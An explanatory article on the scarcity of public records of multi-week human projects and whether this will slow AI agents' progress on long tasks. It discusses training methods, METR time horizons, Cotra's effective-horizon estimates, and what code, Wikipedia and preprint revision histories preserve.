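# The scarcity of training data recording multi-week human projects

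## How AI agents learn from records of work

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text and code from examples. Most of these examples come from published web pages, books, articles and software, which are mostly finished work. A project record is a log of a long piece of work that includes the intermediate decisions, dead ends and revisions as well as the result. Few records covering several weeks of work are public. AI researchers disagree about how much this scarcity matters for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer largely on their own.

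### An invented example: the billing system

Suppose an engineer spends four weeks, or 160 working hours, moving a company's billing system from an old database to a new one. The company keeps its working files private but publishes a copy of the billing software, which it updates whenever a project ends.

| Week and hours | What happened | What the company's files hold | What the public could later see |
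|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14 h) | Reads the old code; asks two colleagues why it rounds some invoices down | Chat with one colleague; the other talk was in a corridor | Nothing |
| 1 (10 h) | Writes a first design: switch billing off for one night and copy everything at once | A design document | Nothing |
| 1 (16 h) | Writes the copying program | Saved versions of the program | Nothing |
| 2 (14 h) | The first trial copy takes 11 hours; the engineer gets it down to 7 | Saved versions, machine logs | Nothing |
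| 2 (2 h) | Meeting: the finance team explains that customers abroad pay during the night, so billing can stop for minutes at most | A calendar entry; nobody took minutes | Nothing |
| 2 (4 h) | Abandons the first design and clears it off the test machine | One chat message, without the reason | Nothing |
| 2 (20 h) | Compares two other designs; decides to run both databases side by side and move customers in batches | A second design document, silent about the first | Nothing |
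| 3 (28 h) | Builds the second design | Saved versions | The code in its final form |
| 3 (12 h) | A test shows 312 invoices off by one cent; the engineer traces this to the rounding rule from week one | Test logs, the correction | One corrected line, without the reason |
| 4 (12 h) | Rewrites parts after a colleague's review | Review comments | The code in its final form |
| 4 (24 h) | Moves the customers in batches; pauses once when the new database slows down | Machine logs, chat | Nothing |
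| 4 (4 h) | Combines 61 saved versions into one set of code changes | The set of changes | The set of changes and a four-line description |

The last row is the finished work. The project record would be all twelve rows in order, with the reasons that connect them. Before the meeting, the engineer had spent 40 hours, a quarter of the project, on a design that left no public trace, and only the people in the room remember why it was dropped. Other losses are smaller. For example, a public reader can find the line that corrects the rounding but cannot tell that finding the fault took a day and a half. If the company had kept its billing software private, as most companies do, the last column would be empty.

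### What each stage of training takes in and adjusts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers that start out random. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all adjust these parameters, but they differ in the data they use and in what counts as an improvement.

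Training begins with pretraining on a massive body of text, usually from web crawls, books and articles, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes. The model predicts each next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The loss, which measures how bad the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Pretraining can use so much text because the correct answer is always the next token, so nobody has to label anything. Almost the entire internet has already served as pretraining data, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer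 and colleagues (2026).

Pretraining on public data can include only the part of the billing project shown in the last column of the table. A model would learn which lines of code tend to follow others in this type of change, but it would never have to predict a sentence like "this design fails because customers abroad pay at night", because nobody published one.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, thousands to millions of them, each pairing a request with the answer the model should give. For models that generate text the loss stays the same as in pretraining and only the data change, as van Duijn and colleagues point out. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

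loss = − average over examples of Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the demonstrated answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given everything before it. Lowering this loss makes the model more likely to reproduce the demonstrations, including whatever habits they contain. If the billing example consists of only a request and the final code, fine-tuning trains the model to go directly from the request to the code. To train it on the four weeks of work in between, somebody would have to write down, step by step, what the engineer saw, decided and did.

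Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't require demonstrated answers, only tasks and a way to score attempts at them. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop. The current model makes several attempts at each task, a scorer gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an update makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The updated model then makes the next batch of attempts. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences, or a program such as a unit test, which checks whether code does what it should. According to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook on RL, fine-tuning teaches form, learned preferences teach taste, and RL scored by a program teaches judgment.

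A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task with one another. Each attempt receives an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model tries a coding task four times and passes the test once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update adjusts the probabilities of the tokens in each attempt accordingly. The basic form of the method treats all tokens in an attempt alike, so a pointless detour in the successful attempt also becomes more likely. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although the attempts use as much computing as any others. Generating attempts takes from about half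 to more than 90% of the time of a training step in the measurements that Gholipour and colleagues report.

### Agents, environments and trajectories

A language model alone only returns text. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools and reading their results until a task ends. Ordinary code called a harness runs this loop by building the model's prompts, passing the model's commands to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and feeding back the results. Developers usually begin with a pretrained model, fine-tune it to issue tool commands in the right form, and then apply reinforcement learning. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this order as its starting point.

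The environment is the real or simulated workspace where an agent trains or takes a test, together with its tasks and a scoring method. For the billing job, it could be a machine with a copy of the old database, an empty new database and a program that compares the invoices from both, though the finance team would be harder to include.

A trajectory is the ordered sequence of what a person or an agent observed, thought and did during a task. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes an agent's trajectory as

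τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T)

where o₀ is the task, each a is something the agent put out, such as a command, and each later o is what the environment returned. In the engineer's case one o would be the log entry showing that the trial copy took 11 hours, and the next a would be the first attempt to speed it up. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by an agent, and the trajectory it leaves. When a model merely answers questions, a rollout is typically one prompt and one response. With agents it becomes many rounds of exchange among model, tools and environment, as *Agent-R1* (2025) explains. The reward often still comes only once. In the setup of *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, only the last token of the whole trajectory receives one, so a four-week job would yield a single number for everything that happened in it.

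AI agents leave a more complete record of their work than people do. Everything an agent reads and writes passes through its harness as text, which the harness can easily save. An engineer's work includes corridor conversations, meetings and a good deal of silent thinking, so even a company's complete files would record only part of it.

A model can also use a record without being trained on it. Text in the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, influences what the model does next but doesn't change its parameters. An agent that reads the engineer's second design document before starting work can follow it, but it won't retain anything from the document when it does another job without it. Four weeks of work can also produce more text than the context window can hold.

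### What a time horizon measures

To say how long a task agents can handle, researchers mostly use a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it as the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, that an agent completes half the time. They hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and timed them on most of 170 tasks. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out the one shell script among four file names. One eight-hour task was to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it ran 30 times faster on graphics chips. Agents then attempted the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

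probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the time horizon.

A time horizon therefore measures how long a task takes people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The billing project would still be a 160-hour task if an agent finished it in 20 hours. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would not be a thousand-hour task, even if it took an agent a month, because METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times. According to METR, the typical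 long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems, like the one-cent errors in week three, that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

The measure counts the hours of professionals who came to each task without background knowledge, much like new hires. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. The billing engineer knew the company, so an outsider might have needed far more than 160 hours for the same result. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the measure's limits. As of that note, in January 2026, no task in the suite involved repeated exchanges with a person, so none resembled the meeting in week two.

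Even timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of its task suite, contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26.

METR counts a working month as 167 hours, slightly longer than the billing project. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and extending that trend put the first month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. By November 2026 the best agents had reached about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Such forecasts assume that whatever took agents from tasks of minutes to tasks of days will also take them to tasks of months. If that progress depended on examples that are plentiful for short tasks and scarce for month-long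 ones, growth should slow as tasks lengthen. But the scarcity is no reason to expect a delay if agents can learn month-long work without human records of it.

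## The claim that missing project records will slow agents

The argument that agents will slow down for lack of project records has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Projects that last weeks depend on skills that short tasks hardly use, such as revising a plan or giving up an approach that isn't working.
2. Models learn a skill mainly from data that shows somebody using it.
3. Public data rarely shows these skills in use, because people mostly publish finished work.
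4. The substitutes, such as paying experts to record their projects or letting models practice month-long tasks, cost too much or teach too little.
5. Agents will therefore improve more slowly once tasks take a person longer than about a day.

In *The Conversations Beneath the Code*, Kim (2026) makes the fullest case for this claim as it applies to software engineering. Kim writes that public code captures "artifacts, not deliberation". Engineers deliberate in design reviews, chat threads and whiteboard conversations, and they have done most of their thinking by the time they type a request to an AI system. In Kim's example, an engineer asks an agent to set up a scheduling program on a new group of machines. The documentation is out of date because a team enlarged the group the previous Tuesday. An engineer who attended the meeting about the change will mention it in the request, but if the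 engineer wasn't there, the agent will rely on the documentation and fail, perhaps without anyone noticing.

The agent in this example lacks a fact about one company's machines. Training on other companies' records wouldn't supply that fact, but it might teach the agent a habit, such as asking what has changed recently. Similarly, an agent couldn't learn from any training data that this billing system has customers who pay at night, but it could learn to ask who uses a system before planning to switch it off. Kim hopes to teach such habits by recording whole teams at work, including their conversations.

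Some of Kim's evidence is already old. It dates from early 2025, when agents completed almost all tasks that took people under four minutes and fewer than one in ten of those that took over four hours. By July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) had reported that agents finished week-long programming tasks in a benchmark called MirrorCode, though they never fully solved 8 of its 25 target programs. If Kim's conclusion still holds, the slowdown has to come in tasks that take several weeks instead of one day, or in work unlike programming benchmarks.

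Other writers accept the shortage but draw different conclusions from it. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) calls data with long chains of dependent steps critically scarce, but tries to build it from public code changes. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* guesses that a model's training is perhaps 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Developers prefer such tasks because they are quick and easy to grade, whereas a model cannot practice founding a company a billion times a day. *Beyond The Last Horizon* still says that progress on long tasks may well speed up.

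### Whether long projects need skills of their own

Their reason concerns premise 1. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, part of a dispute about such forecasts, lists the skills involved: making and revising plans, sensing which directions are promising, breaking a task into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Specialized knowledge matters most on short tasks, but these general skills matter most on long ones because the worker uses them repeatedly.

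If that is right, an agent may need to learn them only once. An agent that can divide a project into stages and recover when a stage fails would have most of what it needs for a project of any length. The AI Futures Project therefore expects that moving from one-second tasks to one-day tasks requires more new skills than moving from one-year tasks to tasks lasting a hundred thousand years. On this view, premise 1 is true but the slowdown doesn't follow, because records of moderately long projects might be enough to teach agents these skills.

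Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a reason to doubt premise 1 itself. It attributes much of agents' success on very large software engineering (SWE) tasks to how easy the results are to check. Easy checking helps developers train a model on such tasks, and it lets the agent keep working on its own until the checks pass. In the billing project, a program can compare 10,000 old and new invoices in minutes, but it can't determine whether the finance team will accept a night without billing. If ease of checking decides what agents can do, long projects are hard mostly because they contain more questions that a program can't answer.

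At least five other things could explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks, and project records would help with only some of them.

| Why longer tasks may be harder | What project records could do about it |
|---|---|
| They are less well defined and call for judgment or taste | Help, if the records give reasons for decisions and show how the decisions turned out |
| They call for narrower expertise | Help a little; manuals or short exercises in the same field might do as well |
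| They take more steps, and any step can go wrong by chance | Help mainly with recovering from errors; practice and automatic checks do more for reliability |
| They fill the context window with the agent's own output, including its mistakes, which is unlike the text it trained on | Help little, since human records contain human output; the agent's own rollouts are a closer match |
| They require the agent to budget time and resources and to drop failing approaches | Help, if the records show times and costs, though an agent works at a different pace from a person |

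Under the third explanation, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from an error completes 77% of five-step tasks but only 8% of fifty-step tasks. At 99% per step, the figures are 95% and 61%. A small gain in reliability would therefore make a large difference to long tasks without any new records. But this model assumes a constant error rate, which fits agents badly. Their measured failure rate falls as a task goes on, and they can handle much longer tasks in some fields than in others.

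*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) evaluated agents on long AI research tasks and found that all of them were good at carrying out an approach once they had chosen it. They differed more in how they framed the problem and used feedback. This fits a shortage of judgment and strategy, which project records could address, better than a shortage of technical knowledge. The paper also suggests training on pairs of cases, one where earlier experience helped and one where it misled. Project records that include dead ends would be a natural place to look for such pairs.

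### Whether experience of long projects is necessary

Premise 2 seems to fail for people. Suppose someone's whole education consisted of hard, varied projects of about eight hours each. They would probably struggle at first with a year-long project, but learn from it and finish it. If so, long projects require general ability and the capacity to learn on the job, but little or no practice on other long projects.

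On the other hand, people who run research projects well have usually done a few of similar length before, and students who have written only three-paragraph essays often have trouble with a long paper. Perhaps people do need examples of long projects, but very few, because they learn well from little data. Models need far more examples of most things, so we could then infer little about them from people. The AI Futures Project adds that people also inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, during which their ancestors pursued long-term goals such as finding mates. These arguments all rely on anecdotes and thought experiments.

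*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) provides experimental evidence for models, on a much smaller scale. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on trajectories of a stronger model's command-line work. They made four versions of the training data by cutting off every trajectory after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. Each trained model then attempted every task in a benchmark eight times.

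| Tokens kept | Training time | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from an error | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 hours | 78 | 61 | 24 |
| 8,000 | 22 hours | 97 | 72 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 35 hours | 111 | 82 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 51 hours | 110 | 83 | 26 |

The rise from 78 to 111 supports premise 2. Recovery from errors tends to come late in a trajectory, and models trained on the later parts recovered more often. But keeping more tokens also adds training text, so length may not explain the whole gain. A model produced all the trajectories, which counts against the idea that only human records will work.

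After 12,000 tokens the benefit stopped. Dang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A short cutoff leaves out later behavior, but with a long one the trajectories increasingly diverge, so the model trains on fewer examples of each kind of situation. They got better results by training first on the short versions and then adding only the continuations to which the resulting model assigned the highest probability. This raised the number of successful attempts at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126, and half of the long data was enough for 122. If the same trade-off holds for projects lasting weeks, where two histories can have almost nothing in common, adding many unselected records could help less than expected. The experiment doesn't show whether it holds, because 16,000 tokens is a tiny fraction of a month's work.

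### Effective horizon length

A developer without project records could let a model practice long projects by trial and error. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, offers a way to estimate how much computing that would take. The report estimates the computing needed to train transformative AI (TAI), here meaning AI that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. One of its main quantities is the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines as the amount of data required to determine whether a small change to an AI system makes it better or worse.

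Cotra measures it in subjective seconds, the time the experience would take at human speed. It can be much shorter than the task. A month-long project has an effective horizon of about an hour if each hour brings feedback that reliably shows whether the work is going well. It approaches a month if the only informative signal is whether the project succeeded. The formula is:

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

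F is the number of computing operations the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and P is the number of parameters. The model needs K·P^α data points, each lasting one horizon. Cotra's central estimates are roughly 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α.

Cotra works through the case of a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. It has 3 billion parameters, performs 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and needs an hour of play per data point. The number of data points is 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 65 billion. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds and 10¹¹ operations gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which Cotra prices at some $200 million. Changing only the horizon gives the following:

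| Experience per useful signal | Operations | Cost at Cotra's 2020 price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.9 × 10²³ | $4 million |
| 1 hour | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | $230 million |
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | $39 billion |

A signal that takes a month makes training about 10,000 times as expensive as one that takes a minute. That ratio stays the same even though computing has become cheaper since, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated how fast the supply of effective computing would grow. The number of data points also stays the same, at 65 billion month-long attempts. Cotra's median estimates for a transformative model range from 10³¹ operations if effective horizons are typically around half a minute to 10³⁸ if they are around a year.

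Project records could help by shortening the horizon, since imitating the billing engineer's record gives a training signal at every token instead of a single reward after 160 hours. Cotra lists imitating expert transcripts as one way to turn a long-horizon problem into a short-horizon one. Human feedback is another, if the people giving it can tell early which actions will work.

The main objection is that skills learned on short tasks transfer to long ones. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, points out that developers can do most of the training on short tasks and add a small amount on long ones. Using the long task's full length in the formula then overestimates the compute needed. Suppose one data point in a hundred lasts a working month and the others last a minute. The average is about 101 minutes, so training takes about 100 times as much compute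 as it would with one-minute data points alone. If only one in a million lasts a month, the compute needed rises by 1%. Even that share would come to 65,000 month-long data points in the video-game example, which is a lot for anyone collecting records of human projects.

So a great deal depends on how much long experience a model needs in addition to short experience. Cotra illustrates this by supposing that a fraction q of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, up to skills that take 32 years. If q is 0.8, the effective horizon is 15 minutes, and if q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years. Cotra was very unsure which was closer to the truth. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota had an effective horizon of about two minutes, yet it beat people at games that last about twenty. It won mostly through fast, precise combat, while its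 strategy over the whole game, which is the kind of skill premise 1 is about, remained mediocre.

Measurements haven't settled the question. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* discusses experiments in which the multiplier in the formula varied greatly between reinforcement learning environments, as Cotra had assumed. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes the evidence as inconclusive and horizon length as very hard to measure, and expresses doubt that anyone can use the formula for precise forecasts.

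### Whether records are the right remedy

Premise 3 is also open to challenge, because finished work contains clues to the thinking behind it. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) proposes training a model to reconstruct the unstated thoughts that led to a text and then to learn from the text and the thoughts together. In the billing project, a model might well work out why the engineer corrected the rounding line. But the abandoned design had no effect on the published code, so the best guess about it from that code is hardly better than a guess about what engineers on such projects usually try first.

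Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* accepts that current models need many painstakingly recorded examples of expert work, but suggests this is because they lack the core of what makes people good learners. People learn to operate a robot by remote control with very little training, so a system with human-like learning wouldn't need so much data either. On this view, progress may be slow, but the solution is a better learning algorithm, because more records would only help with one field of work at a time.

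### What would count for and against the claim

Kim names three results that would refute the paper's position. The first is a matched experiment in which models trained on recorded team conversations do no better on long projects than models trained on exchanges between a single developer and an AI. The second is that pilot recordings fail to improve scores on long tasks. The third is that synthetic data and automatically scored practice keep producing gains as fast as they did in the year before the paper.

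That last result would be the easiest to observe, but it wouldn't test every premise. If time horizons keep doubling until they reach several months, the prediction of a slowdown is wrong. Premise 2 could still be right, because developers might have bought or generated the missing records in the meantime. A slowdown wouldn't prove the claim either, because progress could slow even if records were plentiful, since long rollouts use more computing and long projects are harder to score.

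Controlled comparisons would be more informative. Researchers could train two copies of a model on equal amounts of text, one on records of multi-week projects and the other on records of day-long tasks from the same field. If the first copy did better on multi-week projects but no better on day-long ones, that would support the claim. A model that ran month-long projects well without ever having trained on anything longer than a day would be evidence against it. Comparing projects of equal length would help test Redwood Research's explanation. If agents complete the ones that are easy to check automatically and fail the others, length is probably not the main obstacle.

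## What revision histories of code, wikis and papers preserve

Some people publish their intermediate steps. Open-source programmers share the history of their code along with the code, Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, and researchers often post several versions of a paper. Many of these histories cover months or years of work, so they are an obvious place to look for project records. Their value depends on how often people save their work and how much they tidy it up before others see it.

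### Code: commits, pull requests and issues

Most programmers save their work with Git, a version control system. Each save, called a commit, is a snapshot of the project's files with an author, a date, a short message and a link to the previous commit. Programmers usually work on a branch, a separate line of development, and then open a pull request to ask the project's maintainers to merge the branch into the main version. Reviewers comment on the request, and the programmer may add commits in response. Many projects also keep issues, which are discussion threads about faults or requested features. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) reports that one archive, Software Heritage, holds the histories of more than 370 million projects.

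A commit can cover hours or days of work. In *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories*, Negara, Vakilian and colleagues studied what happens between commits by recording 1,652 hours of work in the editing software of 24 programmers. Among the 15 whose commits they could track, 37% of code changes never reached version control because the programmer overwrote them before the next commit. Of these, 78% were real changes, not just ones that undid an earlier change or switched a piece of code off and on. The recorder also captured 9,639 test sessions, which leave no trace in commits, although a failed test is often the reason for the next change.

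Many projects then discard the commits as well. In squash-merging, a maintainer collapses all the commits of a pull request into one when accepting it. Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu point out in *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) that three weeks of work, with twenty commits and several reviewers, then looks like a single change made by one person on one day. In the eight well-known squash-merging projects they examined, 35% to 65% of merged requests contained more than one commit. Across public GitHub projects with over 1,000 commits, the share with at least one squashed request rose from 18% in 2016 to 39% in 2025. Because a project needs only one squashed request to be counted, this shows how widely the practice has spread but not how much history it removes. The loss is partly reversible, because the original commits stay attached to the pull request, and Bock and colleagues could count them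 through GitHub's programming interface.

Programmers can also rewrite a branch by editing, combining or deleting old commits and then forcing the public copy to match. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Rapaport and colleagues compared successive archived copies of 111 million repositories (a repository is a project's files together with their history) and found missing commits in 1.1% of them. Mockus (2026), in *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*, used a log of uploads to GitHub and found forced rewrites in a quarter of 78 million repositories. The second figure is probably more accurate, because a commit that was online for only a day can appear and disappear between archived copies.

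According to Mockus, rewriting had removed at least 6.5% of the 1.1 billion commits in the log. Many of these changes survive under a new identifier, so the figure doesn't measure abandoned ideas. The method also can't detect from the log when a whole branch is deleted, which is how a programmer would typically discard a failed experiment.

The best measurement of work that never made it into a finished product comes from Linux. For *Continuously Mining Distributed Version Control Systems*, German, Adams and Hassan (2016) checked all the public Linux repositories they could find every three hours throughout 2012. They collected about 135,000 different patches, or sets of changes, and only 43% of them reached the official version that year. Nearly a year later, about 1% of the rest had been added, so most weren't just delayed. The remainder must be mainly rejected patches and changes meant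 for particular editions of Linux, such as Android, and the two are hard to tell apart. The dates were also unreliable, because 38% of the official version's ordinary commits were copies of earlier ones, typically dated two weeks later than the original.

Recovering the lost branches may not help as much as these figures suggest. Kovalenko, Palomba and Bacchelli (2018), in *Mining File Histories*, found that including them only modestly improved techniques that rely on a file's history. But those techniques weren't designed to learn how to run a project, so this is weak evidence about agents. Newer histories are also harder to use as records of human work, because AI agents now make commits, and a function written with an AI assistant looks the same in the history as one written by hand, as Bock and colleagues note.

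If the billing company had worked in public on GitHub and had never squashed or deleted anything, readers would see far more than a four-line description, but they still wouldn't learn why the plan changed.

| Event in the billing project | What the commits would show | What requests and issues might add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer asks why old invoices round down | Nothing | A written question, if it went into an issue | The corridor conversation |
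| The trial copy speeds up from 11 hours to 7 | The changes that made it faster | Nothing | Both timings, which are in the machine logs |
| The finance team explains night payments | Nothing | Nothing, since nobody took minutes | The whole meeting |
| The engineer drops the first design | A copying program that nobody touches again | Perhaps a closed request | The reason |
| A test finds 312 invoices off by one cent | The corrected line | An issue, if somebody opened one | Most of the search for the cause |
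| A colleague reviews the code | The rewritten parts | The colleague's comments | Very little |

The review is the best preserved event because it took place in writing, on the system that keeps the record, while the meeting that decided the project is the worst preserved.

### Wikipedia: page histories and talk pages

Wikipedia has fewer of these gaps. Its software stores a new revision whenever an editor saves a page, with the time, the editor's username or network address and an optional summary of the edit, as Wikipedia's *Help:Page history* explains. Ordinary editors can't rewrite this history. Each article also has a talk page, with its own history, where editors discuss what the article should contain. Most of them never meet, so they settle many disagreements in writing.

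Researchers can get Wikipedia's revision histories in bulk. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) used monthly snapshots, which contain details of every edit and the full text of every revision, to build a dataset covering 47 languages. Deleted pages are an exception. According to *Help:Page history* on MozillaWiki, a wiki of the same type, their histories survive but only administrators can retrieve them.

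If the billing engineer had kept the design document on a wiki page and overwritten the first design with the second, the first would still be in the page history. But the engineer would have had to record the reason for the switch in the edit summary or on the talk page, and editors often don't. *Edisum* (2024) examined a sample of 100 edits to the English Wikipedia. About 80% of the summaries described what had changed, but only 30–40% gave a reason. About 35% were misleading, generally because they were too vague or mentioned only part of the edit.

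Researchers have already trained language models on revision histories. *PEER* (2022) describes a model trained on pairs of successive revisions, with the edit summary standing in for both the editor's plan and the explanation of the edit. To remove vandalism and other poor edits, the researchers left out every edit that somebody later reverted, which would also have removed honest attempts that failed. *Learning to Model Editing Processes* (2022) covers sequences of revisions to whole documents rather than single edits, using both Wikipedia and code.

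Unlike a project, a Wikipedia article also has no deadline, no budget and no point at which it is done. Hundreds of people may edit it over ten years, most of them for a few minutes. A model could learn from its revision history how to improve a text and respond to objections, but the history contains little about dividing a month of work into stages or deciding that an approach has taken too much time.

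### Papers: successive preprint versions

Research papers are closer to what an agent developer would want, since each comes from a project with a goal and an end. Researchers often post a paper as a preprint before a journal or conference accepts it. The largest preprint server, arXiv, held 3,195,172 papers on October 3, 2026, according to *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026). Authors can replace a paper with a new version, and earlier versions stay public. *PreprintToPaper dataset* (2025) includes similar version histories from bioRxiv, a server for biology.

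Most of these histories are short. In *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv*, Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) collected the source files of 2.7 million papers and found more than one version for 1.1 million of them. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) reports that only about 1% of computer science preprints have more than five versions. The histories also start late, because authors have usually finished the experiments and written a complete paper by the time they post a preprint.

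In *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) logged the keystrokes behind five computer science preprints over four months, recording 61,504 writing actions. The writers added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000. Most of the deleted text never appeared in a posted version, so comparing those versions would reveal few of the deletions. Models fine-tuned on the log became better at predicting a writer's next action. They also alternated between planning, drafting and revising in a more humanlike way, although the quality of their text still lagged.

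Even this log records the writing of a paper, not the research behind it. An experiment that failed in the second week would be missing from the log if nobody wrote about it. For four of the five papers, only one of the three or four authors took part.

Peer reviews can supply some of the missing reasons. *CASIMIR* (2024) compiled 15,646 articles, mostly on machine learning and related fields, with an average of 3.5 versions each. It matches successive versions sentence by sentence and includes the reviews, so a model can be trained on a criticism together with the change that may have answered it. Many revisions are minor, though. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022) collected 31,631 revisions of Wikipedia articles, paper abstracts and news stories, and sorted edits by their purpose. Four of its categories (fluency, coherence, clarity and style) cover edits that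 leave the meaning unchanged, which can teach a model to write better but not to run a project better.

A few far more complete records have ended up on arXiv because authors upload the source files for their papers and often forget to clean them up first. Pennekamp and colleagues found 74 submissions that contained an entire Git repository with its editing history. Some uploaded files also linked to documents anyone could open, including revision logs, to-do lists and meeting minutes. These come close to real project records, but there are very few of them and their authors never meant to publish them.

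### daVinci-Agency: rebuilding long tasks from pull requests

None of these histories shows a whole project from the inside. They do show the order in which people solved a series of related problems, and what the solutions looked like. *daVinci-Agency* uses that to create long tasks, and then has an agent do the work again while software records every step. The procedure has five stages:

1. The researchers chose nine public repositories, including the scientific computing libraries NumPy and SciPy. Together these had 61,810 pull requests.
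2. They linked requests into chains wherever a commit message or review comment explicitly referred to an earlier request. Request 21 might build on request 15, for example, with unrelated work in between.
3. A language model read each request and the human-written code, then wrote a task for the agent. The task explained the problem and named the relevant files but withheld the solution. The agent also received an overview of the whole chain at the start.
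4. An agent running on GLM-4.6, an openly available Chinese model, worked through the tasks in order. For each task it started from the project's real code at that point in its history, with its own earlier changes added on top.
5. GLM-4.6 also served as the grader. It compared the agent's code with the human code and gave a score from 0 to 1. If the score was below 0.8, the agent received written feedback and could revise its work, up to three times. The researchers discarded attempts that still fell short.

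They then fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 239 of the resulting trajectories, which averaged 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls. For comparison, they trained it on two variants of the data, single pull requests and chains of pull requests that were merely next to each other in time. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), Toolathlon (office and computing tasks across many applications), DS-1000 (data science code), τ²-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline) and SciCode (scientific programming). The scores are fractions of tasks completed.

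| Training data for GLM-4.6 | Samples | Average | SWE-bench | Toolathlon | Shop | Airline | DS-1000 | SciCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 0.441 | 0.608 | 0.157 | 0.675 | 0.620 | 0.522 | 0.062 |
| Single requests | 2,786 | 0.315 | 0.166 | 0.120 | 0.590 | 0.465 | 0.396 | 0.154 |
| Requests in order of time | 600 | 0.425 | 0.616 | 0.213 | 0.472 | 0.525 | 0.541 | 0.185 |
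| Requests linked by reference | 239 | 0.475 | 0.632 | 0.231 | 0.707 | 0.597 | 0.526 | 0.154 |

The linked chains gave the best average with the fewest samples. On Toolathlon, the score rose from 0.157 to 0.231, a relative gain of 47%. But Toolathlon has only 108 tasks, so the model completed just eight more, and some of that gain could be luck. On SWE-bench, which has 500 tasks, the model solved 12 more.

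### How much the human history contributed

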